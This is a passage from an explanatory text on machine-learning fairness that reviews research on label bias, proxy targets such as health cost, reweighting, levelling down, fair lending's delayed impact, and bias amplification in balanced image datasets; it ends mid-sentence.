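Sariola and colleagues measure fairness by the false positive rate of younger applicants minus that of older ones. A positive gap means that, among people labelled as not deserving a callback, the classifier approves the younger ones more often. They give a small invented example of how this measure can mislead:

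| | Labelled negative | Of these, approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, recorded labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, recorded labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Younger, corrected labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, corrected labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

Suppose 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and 20 older applicants should have got callbacks but didn't. Correcting the labels adds the 20 younger applicants to the younger negatives and removes the 20 older applicants from the older negatives. The classifier had approved 15 applicants in each group of 20. Changing these 40 labels increases the gap from 10 points to about 31, although the classifier's predictions stay the same.

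The result depends on which 40 labels change. If the classifier had approved none of these 40 people, both corrected rates would be 25% and the gap would disappear. If it had approved all 40, the gap would be about 42 points. An auditor who knows only how many labels are wrong therefore can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

### Two corrections, tested on two sets of labels

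The first correction in the study randomly deletes training records of older applicants who got no callback until both groups have the same callback rate. In the full dataset, it would delete about 6,300 résumés. The labels on the remaining records do not change.

The second correction changes labels, much like Kamiran and Calders' relabelling, but it chooses them by the estimated effect of age on each applicant. Sariola and colleagues first train a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from a résumé and an age group. They then run each résumé through it twice, once as a younger applicant and once as an older one:

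$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \hat{P}(\text{callback} \mid x, \text{younger}) - \hat{P}(\text{callback} \mid x, \text{older})$$

If the forest gives a résumé a 24% chance of a callback with the younger age and 15% with the older one, the estimated effect of age is 9 percentage points. The algorithm takes a callback away from the younger applicant with the largest estimated effect, gives one to an older applicant, and repeats until the two groups' callback rates are equal. Stopping at equal rates is justified here because ages were randomly assigned to the résumés, whereas an analyst with ordinary records could only assume that the rates should be equal.

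Sariola and colleagues trained forests and neural networks on the different versions of the data and had each classifier approve the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores. For the forests, the gaps in false positive rates were as follows, in percentage points:

| Training data | Tested on recorded labels | Tested on repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.8 | |
| Equal callback rates | −3.1 | 4.2 |
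| Repaired labels | | 1.7 |
| Equal callback rates, discrimination doubled | −3.8 | 13.3 |
| Repaired labels, discrimination doubled | | 4.9 |

On the recorded labels, deleting records seemed to turn a gap against older applicants into a small one in their favour. On the repaired labels, the gap was still against them. The neural network trained on equalised callback rates had an even larger gap on the repaired labels, 9.5 points. Repairing the training labels as well cut the forest's gap by 60%, at a cost of about one point of AUC. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

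Sariola and colleagues doubled the discrimination by randomly deleting older applicants who had received callbacks until the gap in callback rates was 10 points. The results of the two tests then differed by 17 points instead of 7.

They also imitated ordinary data, in which qualifications vary with age, by selecting résumés so that 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. After the callback rates were made equal, the forest's gap was −8 points on the recorded labels and 14.5 on the repaired ones, and the neural network's was −11 and 27. In this version, however, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The repair still makes their callback rates equal, so someone who thinks it is fair for employers to reward Spanish would not accept the repaired labels as correct.

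### How far to trust the repaired labels

Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true quality of the fictional applicants. The repaired labels are estimates, and the same method produces both the training labels and the test labels used to evaluate it. A classifier trained on repaired labels should do well on test labels repaired the same way, even if the repair picked the wrong people.

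The published algorithm also doesn't match the reasoning behind it, which implies relabeling the older applicants who would have gained most from being younger. The algorithm instead picks those with the smallest estimated gain. If this is not just a misprint, it could inflate the result. A small or negative gain often means that the forest gives the applicant a fairly high score as an older person, so a similar classifier will probably approve them. Changing that applicant's label to positive then removes a false positive from the older group and widens the gap.

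The size of the change is also hard to explain. In the full data, about 408 swaps are enough to equalise the callback rates. Even if the classifier had approved everybody whose label changed, the younger group's false positive rate could rise by at most 408/11,304, or 3.6 points, and the older group's could fall by at most 408/21,537, or 1.9 points. The gap could therefore change by at most 5.5 points, but the forest's gap changed by 7.3. With discrimination doubled, the limit is about 11 points and the reported change is 17. Either the repair changed more labels than it needed to, or the two tests differed in some other way.

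This experiment also allows a test that needs no labels. Because the résumés are alike, a classifier that treats age as irrelevant should approve the same share of each group. The study focuses on false positive rates, but these should be close to the approval rates here, since about 84% of applicants have negative labels and the classifiers are only slightly better than guessing (the uncorrected forest had an AUC of 0.576, and guessing gives 0.5). The gap of −3.1 points therefore suggests that the forest approved slightly more of the older applicants, in which case deleting records overcorrected.

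A gap in false positives on repaired labels doesn't contradict this. If two groups have equal approval rates and equal shares of deserving people, the group with fewer false positives must have more true positives. Here that would mean more deserving older applicants were approved, which is hard to call discrimination against them. The small example's arithmetic is correct and shows that wrong labels can hide a gap, but the experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the hidden gap was.

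The setting is also unusually easy in one respect. Only two of the inputs that Sariola and colleagues gave the classifiers depend on age, the applicant's age group and a code for the type of work history on the résumé, so removing them should have brought the approval rates close together. With real applicants, many other features would reveal age.

### When cost stands in for illness

A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Such programs covered roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to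 2015.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The program used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

The score was roughly calibrated for both groups as a prediction of cost. In the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

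If $Y$ is cost, $Y^*$ is health need and $R$ is the score, the program came close to satisfying the first of these conditions but not the second:

$$E[Y \mid R, A=1] = E[Y \mid R, A=0] \qquad E[Y^* \mid R, A=1] = E[Y^* \mid R, A=0]$$

The difference arises because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for those with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts cost perfectly would therefore give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally sick white patients.

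An audit of selection rates would have been misleading in a different way, because the program appeared to favour Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Enforcing demographic parity would have reduced the number of Black patients who qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically to 46.5%.

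Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model:

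| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding the outcome it was trained on, so we can't choose a label by comparing accuracy. The differences in accuracy are also modest, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles.

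The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, features and training process, so the drop is good evidence that the label caused most of the excess.

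Obermeyer's team released a synthetic version of the hospital data to protect patients' privacy. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare the effect of choosing a different label with the effect of choosing a different model that predicts the same label about equally well. Switching labels changed which patients qualified much more often than switching models did. Some patients, however, qualified under every weighting of the three labels.

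Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weighted average of the three predictions that would select the largest share of Black patients. The best average put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost, and still captured each of the outcomes reasonably well. This kind of search is useful when several targets are defensible and nobody can say which is best. It doesn't show that the weights match patients' needs, because they were chosen to maximise the share of Black patients.

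*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a statistic for choosing labels before deployment, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the statistic differed between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not detectably when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed with every label. A developer could use such a statistic to reject a bad label, but not to find a better one that nobody has collected.

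### When more information makes predictions worse

A developer who can't replace the label can still choose the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available input can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. This contradicts the usual advice to include them all because a model can give no weight to those that don't help.

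Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police make more arrests for the same behaviour. That person has probably committed fewer offences. If living there has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend again, yet they may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests therefore makes it better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

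In general, let $X$ be the features already in the model and $Z$ a candidate feature. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out reduces the mean squared error for the true outcome whenever these two average covariances have opposite signs:

$$E[\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \qquad E[\text{Cov}(Y^*, Z \mid X)]$$

The developer can calculate the first from the data. The second involves $Y^*$, so the developer usually has to infer its sign from knowledge of how the label arose.

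Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic hospital data by training two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, while a simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. The simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and more Black patients, however many places the care programme had. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have had no reason to choose the simpler one.

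### Labels as measurements

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use terms from social science to distinguish real traits from measurements of them, much as Friedler and colleagues do. A trait such as health need is a construct, and the procedure that turns it into a number is its operationalisation. Construct validity means that the number captures the construct.

Callbacks and health costs share a weakness as measurements. A callback depends on the applicant's suitability and the employer's attitude to age, and cost depends on the patient's illness and their access to care. In both, the second influence differs between groups, and a model trained to predict the label learns the two together.

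Checking predictions against new records with the same kind of label doesn't show whether that label is biased. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures is reassuring only if somebody has already validated one of them. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with other risk scores that also count arrests as crimes. A fairness test that uses the training label has the same problem, because it compares predictions with the labels whose bias it is supposed to detect.

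Some measurement faults can be detected without an outside reference. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, and it is hard to believe that such an experienced teacher's effectiveness changed that much. Repeating a measurement can reveal that it is unstable, but it can't reveal a stable bias, such as men's tendency to exaggerate their height on dating websites more than women do.

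To find a stable bias, an auditor needs information from outside the label. In the résumé experiment this was random assignment, and in the hospital it was diagnoses and laboratory results. But patients who see doctors less often may have fewer recorded diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions could still understate the needs of Black patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes this problem for diabetes, where a model can be well calibrated to doctors' diagnoses and still underestimate the true risk for racial minorities.

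*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tries to correct diabetes diagnoses by modelling the measurement explicitly. It treats disease severity as unobserved and assumes that patients are diagnosed once their severity passes a threshold that depends on whether they have health insurance. When tested against data on who actually had diabetes, the model was well calibrated and predicted risk better than ordinary regressions on the diagnoses. But the diagnoses alone aren't enough to determine the thresholds, just as the employer's records weren't enough to tell the accurate world from the mislabelled one.

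Even a perfect record of illness may not be the right target. A hospital allocating extra care needs to know how ill patients would become without it, but its records show how ill they became with the care they received. A patient who stayed well because of intensive treatment therefore appears to have little need. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels can't completely solve this problem, because no record shows what would have happened to the same patient under different care.

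## Who bears the cost when group rates are made equal?

The hospital program in the last section missed sick patients because its label recorded cost. Closing a gap between groups can also make a classifier miss sick patients, even if every label is accurate. Ionescu and colleagues designed their simulations of reweighting to isolate this effect.

In each simulated population of 10,000 people, a classifier predicts who has an illness. The illness's prevalence is always 10% in group B and is 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which makes up a fifth or half of the population. The simulation was run 3,000 times for each of these six combinations. Each time, six kinds of classifier were trained with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights, then tested on people not in the training data.

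The smaller group paid most when it also had the higher prevalence. These are the shares of ill people that logistic regression missed:

| | Group A (20% of people, 13.5% ill) | Group B (80% of people, 10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Reweighted training | 36.8% | 38.9% |

The gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and 74% of that narrowing came from worse results for group A. The reweighted classifier missed about 82 more cases for every 10,000 members of group A. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 members of group A, it missed about 16 more cases in group A and 17 fewer in group B. Reweighting therefore hardly changed how many ill people the classifier missed, but it moved some of the misses from the larger group to the smaller one. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with every classifier, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap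 would think reweighting had harmed no one.

Group A's rate of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six classifiers. The decision tree started with a gap of only 0.3 points between the groups' rates, and reweighting produced a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction. When the smaller group had the lower prevalence, its rate of missed cases instead fell by 11.2 points, while the larger group's rose by 2.0.

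Someone could defend even the first result, because ill people in group B were originally more likely to be missed and the two rates are now nearly equal. But a hospital that adopted reweighting to find more patients in a small, high-risk group would find fewer of them.

### Why the smaller group moves further

The weights multiply the odds that the classifier assigns to each member of a group by the same factor, which is the overall odds of illness divided by the group's own odds. On a logarithmic scale, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, this becomes a shift:

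$$\text{shift for group } a = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$$

The shift moves every group towards the overall prevalence. A large group mostly determines that prevalence, so its own is already close and it moves little. In the table, where the overall prevalence is 10.7%, group B's shift is only +0.08, while group A's is −0.26, which multiplies its members' odds by 0.77. The shift for the higher-prevalence group is −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups are of equal size, and −0.07 when that group is the majority.

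With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier now flags members of group A when their true risk is at least about 57%, and members of group B when it is at least about 48%. It therefore does not flag a patient in group A with a 55% risk but flags one in group B with a 49% risk. The same calculation produced the cut-offs of 69% and 27% in the hiring example.

The formula is exact only for a logistic regression that fits the population correctly, has plenty of data and uses group membership as an input. Hospitals often leave race out of their models, and the weights can then act only through features correlated with race. Ionescu and colleagues expect the effects to be less predictable in that case, and cite a theoretical paper, *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026), in support.

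### When the same shift helps

Reweighting to equalize group rates can raise or lower a group's predicted risk of postpartum depression, depending on the records. Researchers disagree about whether the condition's true prevalence differs by race and ethnicity, but American women from minority groups are less likely to be screened or treated for it. If a minority group has a higher prevalence and its cases are recorded accurately, reweighting lowers its predicted risk, and more of its women go without help. If many of its cases are never recorded, the group appears to have a low prevalence, and reweighting raises its predicted risk.

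For example, suppose that 13.5% of the smaller group are ill but doctors diagnose only half of them, so the group's recorded prevalence is 6.75%. The overall recorded prevalence is then 9.35%, and reweighting raises the group's rate to that figure, which is closer to the true 13.5% but still well below it. Ionescu and colleagues say reweighting may partly correct a bias in such a case, though they did not simulate it. To learn which case it is in, a hospital would need outside evidence, such as a survey that screens a random sample of women from every group.

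### Levelling down

In the simulations, one group gained roughly what the other lost. A correction can also close a gap by making one group worse off without helping anyone, which is called levelling down. For example, a cancer screening program that misses 10% of tumours in one group and 20% in another could equalize its error rates by missing 20% in both.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods allow group rates to be made equal by making the classifier worse for one group, because they measure only the gap between groups and the overall loss of accuracy. Making a good classifier worse for one group is usually easy, but improving it for the other may require new data or a better test, which a training procedure can't supply.

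In 2022, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* reported that existing fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups in image classification by making classifiers worse for every group, with the largest losses in the groups they had served best. The paper advises against using methods designed for simple models on flexible ones.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found levelling down in simulations of an advertising platform. Under strong competition from other advertisers, the most profitable way to show important ads equally often to two groups was to show fewer to the group that had been seeing more. Fixing the total number of these ads prevented this, so the platform lost profit instead of users losing ads.

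Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an ad and those who saw it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

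A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, can accept that levelling down is an improvement, but few people hold this view. Pluralist egalitarians, who also value other things such as health, can say that missing 20% of tumours in both groups is better for equality but much worse overall. This position is consistent, but it doesn't support a method based only on the gap between groups.

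Another reply is that the institution owes both groups the same treatment, whether or not equal outcomes are good in themselves. Someone can hold this view without claiming that the world improves when more tumours are missed, but they still have to explain why the duty is to treat people equally rather than to treat each of them as well as possible.

The philosopher Martin O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we must first say in what ways an inequality is bad. If a gap marks one group as inferior, for example, closing it may benefit that group even if its members receive nothing more. This could justify some levelling down of honours or privileges. The argument is much less convincing for cancer screening, where people whose tumours go undetected could die.

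Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives an institution a reason to collect better data. This argument is also a practical defence of levelling down, but it depends on the improvement happening, because patients are worse off until it does.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A hospital might require the program to find at least 90% of tumours in every group. Making results worse for one group would then never help the program meet the requirement. Minimum rates can also cause harm, since the quickest way to find more tumours is to lower the cut-off, which sends more healthy people for further tests. A related approach, max-min fairness, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares this approach with others, and evaluates each model on both the remaining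 gap between groups and the harm the fairness method does to performance.

### Eight tests of separate cut-offs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group afterwards. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used tool for this in eight evaluations with two or three models each, making 21 combinations of model and data. The evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural loans, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection.

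When the gap in positive predictions was above 20 points at the start, aiming for demographic parity narrowed it in 9 of 14 combinations. When the gap was below 5 points, it grew in 3 of 4. A selection of the results shows how much they varied:

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
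| The same, counting only groups of at least 30 | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| School mathematics, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, with cut-offs chosen on held-out records | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The failures with large initial gaps mostly came from how the gap was measured or how the experiment was set up. The gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and the COMPAS test set contained only one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, so a few people could determine its size. After leaving out groups of fewer than 30, Narla found an improvement in 13 of the 14 combinations. The remaining failure was a random forest that fitted its training records perfectly, which made those records a poor guide for setting the cut-offs.

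The evidence that the tool harms systems with small gaps is weaker. A gap near zero has little room to shrink, and the largest of the three increases was 2.2 points. Two of these increases came from the agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business rather than people. The law school data also appeared twice, so the eight evaluations used only seven independent sources.

In the consumer credit data, gradient boosting originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for people in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. The tool reduced this ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. If a lender refused everyone predicted to default, poorer applicants would be refused at nearly the same rate as richer ones, but far more often than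 before.

Parity may not have caused all of this. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the tool also chose cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy, which tends to produce more positive predictions when positives are rare. Narla did not test the change in cut-offs on its own. The same uncertainty applies to the measured loss of accuracy. On the law school data, accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting but only 1.0 for a random forest with a similar reduction in the gap.

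### Loans that lower credit scores

So far, a positive prediction for someone who would repay has counted as a benefit, and the calculation has stopped there. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to borrowers afterwards. In their model, a borrower who repays gains $c_+$ points on their credit score and one who defaults loses $c_-$ points. For someone who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change from getting a loan is

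$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho - c_-(1-\rho)$$

In the simulations, $c_+$ is 75 and $c_-$ is 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if $\rho$ is above two thirds and lowers it if $\rho$ is below. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects a profit only if $\rho$ is above 80%. People with a $\rho$ between two thirds and 80% would therefore benefit from a loan on average but can't get one from a bank that maximises profit.

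In a hypothetical group of 100 people, ten have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, twenty have a 70% chance and seventy have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans to the group | Average change in the group's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.25 | The bank's choice without a constraint |
| 30 | +6.75 | The best result for the group |
| 40 | +3.0 | Improvement, but less than without a constraint |
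| 48 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 60 | −4.5 | Active harm |

The first extra loans help the group because they go to people with a 70% chance of repaying. The group ends up better off than it would without a constraint if the bank grants fewer than 34 extra loans, and its average score falls if the bank grants more than 48.

The number of loans under demographic parity depends on the other group. Suppose that 60% of its members have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, the bank would lend to 60% of them and 10% of the first group. With the constraint, it chooses the shared rate that earns it the most, which depends on the sizes of the groups:

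- If the first group is less than a quarter of the population, the bank lends to 60% of both groups, and the first group's average score falls.
- If it is between a quarter and a half, the bank lends to 30% of both, which is the best rate for the first group.
- If it is more than half, the bank lends to 10% of both. The first group gains nothing and the second loses most of its loans, so the constraint levels down.

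As with reweighting, a small group has little influence on the shared rate, so its own rate changes the most. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower the disadvantaged group's average score, demographic parity also lowers that average whenever the group is a small enough share of the population.

Equal opportunity can also cause harm. In the invented example, matching the other group's true positive rate would require about 69 loans to the first group, which is even worse than 60. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint. It is often the safer criterion when the groups' score distributions differ only in that one is shifted downwards, but neither criterion is better in every case.

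Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the loss was ten times the profit, demographic parity did not lower it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower Black borrowers' average score in either case.

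"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score if it lends only to people whose expected scores would rise. That condition is plausible for a bank that loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults. A lender that makes money from late fees might not meet it.

In the model, being refused a loan doesn't change anyone's score. The model also doesn't count what borrowers gain from using the money, for example to start a business. It covers one round of lending and only the group's average score, and it assumes that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. If the 70 people whom the bank rates at 50% really had a 70% chance, 60 loans would raise the group's average score by 9 points instead of lowering it by 4.5. Liu and colleagues likewise find that parity is more likely to help when the bank underestimates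 the disadvantaged group's chance of repaying, much as reweighting helps a group whose illnesses are under-recorded.

Their alternative to parity is to choose the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, that means up to 30 loans. The bank would need a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, and it would have to accept a loss on some loans.

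Researchers later tried to estimate these effects from data. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate a rule's delayed impact by reweighting observed outcomes, then use the estimate to choose a better rule. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability that it returns a classifier with an unfair long-term effect. Such methods need records of how earlier loans turned out, which don't exist for people who never received a loan.

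### Groups within groups

The costs can also fall on people whom an audit never looks at as a group. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four categories and hires the following numbers:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | |

An employer hires 70% of younger men and 30% of younger women, yet men and women have the same overall hiring rate, and so do younger and older applicants. An audit of each attribute separately would find no disparity, and reweighting by sex or by age would change nothing because every weight would be 1. To remove the gap, the employer has to treat the four combinations of sex and age as separate groups. Hired younger women then get a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and hired younger men 0.5/0.7 = 0.71.

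The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two sexes, six racial groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. A dataset of 10,000 people has an average of 167 in each. If 10% of people are ill, each group has about 17 cases on average, which is too few for an auditor to measure the rate of missed cases reliably.

Ionescu and colleagues did not simulate intersections of groups but suspect that the drawbacks of reweighting could be larger there. Their formula supports this for groups with a high prevalence. If the group with a prevalence of 13.5% made up 1% of the population instead of 20%, its shift would grow from −0.26 to −0.34. Weights calculated from only a few cases can also be extreme. In a group of 40 people with one recorded case, and an overall prevalence of 10%, that person's record would count four times, and a single wrong diagnosis could change the predictions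 for everyone like them.

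## Does balanced training data produce an unbiased model?

Reweighting may do little when a model fits every training record perfectly, because there are no errors left to weight. Large neural networks, which can have millions of adjustable parameters, often fit their training data this well.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They compared 17 weightings, which counted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data it made no clear difference. Each weighting's answer was decided by a vote among nine networks, and on a typical test image 82% of the weightings gave the same answer. Networks with the same weighting but different random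 starting points agreed about as often (78%).

The reason lies in how training measures error. Suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which it gets example $i$ right, and let $c$ stand for the overall size of its parameters. With the usual error measure, an example with weight $w_i$ contributes roughly

$$w_i\, e^{-c\,m_i} = e^{-(c\,m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

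Training can always reduce this by making $c$ larger, so $c$ keeps growing. A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 256$, about 5.5, from $c\,m_i$, which is a large change when $c\,m_i$ is 6 but a negligible one when it is 600. In the long run, the examples with the smallest margins determine the network's boundary, whatever their weights. Earlier work had proved this for simple linear networks, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory for deep ones.

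Some common training choices preserve some effect of the weights. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which stops $c$ from growing. But the effect of the weights then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the bias the analyst wants to correct. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it didn't preserve the effect. Stopping training early does preserve some of it. Developers usually train the language model BERT on a new task for three or four passes, but the results of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. The weights may therefore still work in ordinary use, though an analyst can't assume so.

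Removing examples worked better than weighting them in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they discarded many of the cat images or many of the dog images from the training data, the network gave the more common label to more test images, and weights meant to offset the imbalance didn't correct this. Duplicating records has the same weakness as weighting, because a copy doesn't move the boundary between the categories. An employer using a very flexible network would do better to drop records from the larger category than to copy records from the smaller one, if it has enough to spare.

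Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLIP the Bias* that a model trained on billions of examples processes each one only a few times. It never fits them all perfectly, so adjusting the data can still affect the model.

### Balanced labels and unlabelled cues

Even when a network does respond to balancing, an analyst can balance only what somebody has labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied this with two collections of photographs of people. COCO's labels list the objects in each photograph, and imSitu's name one activity, such as cooking.

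Researchers trained a network, which they called an attacker, to guess from a photograph's labels alone whether it showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half of the time. They trained another attacker to make the same guess from the predictions of a model that had learned to recognise the objects or activities in the photographs. They then discarded photographs until each label appeared about as often with men as with women, and repeated the test.

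| | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Bias amplification means that a model links a label to a group more strongly than its training data do. To measure it fairly, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then compared how well a classifier could guess gender from each. On the original COCO data, the classifier was right about 60.5% of the time with the noisy labels and 70.5% with the predictions. Balancing the labels by gender left this difference almost unchanged.

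They attribute this to cues in the photographs that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking photographs. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict "cooking" too often for women. Some of these cues lie outside the person. When Wang and colleagues hid every person behind a black box, amplification fell but was still 5.3 points on COCO and 10.1 on imSitu.

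The size of the amplification is less certain than its persistence. The attackers that used predictions saw the model's numerical scores, while those that used labels saw only whether each label was present. Scores contain more information, which may explain part of the difference. Balancing did help somewhat on COCO, where it made guesses from the predictions 7 points less accurate. An attacker's success shows only that the model's outputs still depend on things that differ between men and women, not that the model treats anyone worse.

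Changing the training procedure reduced amplification more than balancing the data did. Wang and colleagues trained the model to learn internal features from which an attacker, trained against it, could not easily predict gender. On the original data, this cut amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered F1, a common measure of accuracy, by only 1 to 2 points. Combining this method with balanced data cut amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but the balanced datasets were much smaller and the resulting models much less accurate.

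### Balancing images and captions

CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned images instead of a fixed list of labels. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, a user supplies several possible captions and CLIP picks the closest.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models of this kind to find out what balancing achieves. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair of image and caption features a woman, let $y$ be 1 if it features a certain occupation, and let $\pi$ be the share of women that the developer wants. Their algorithm looks for weights $q$ that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

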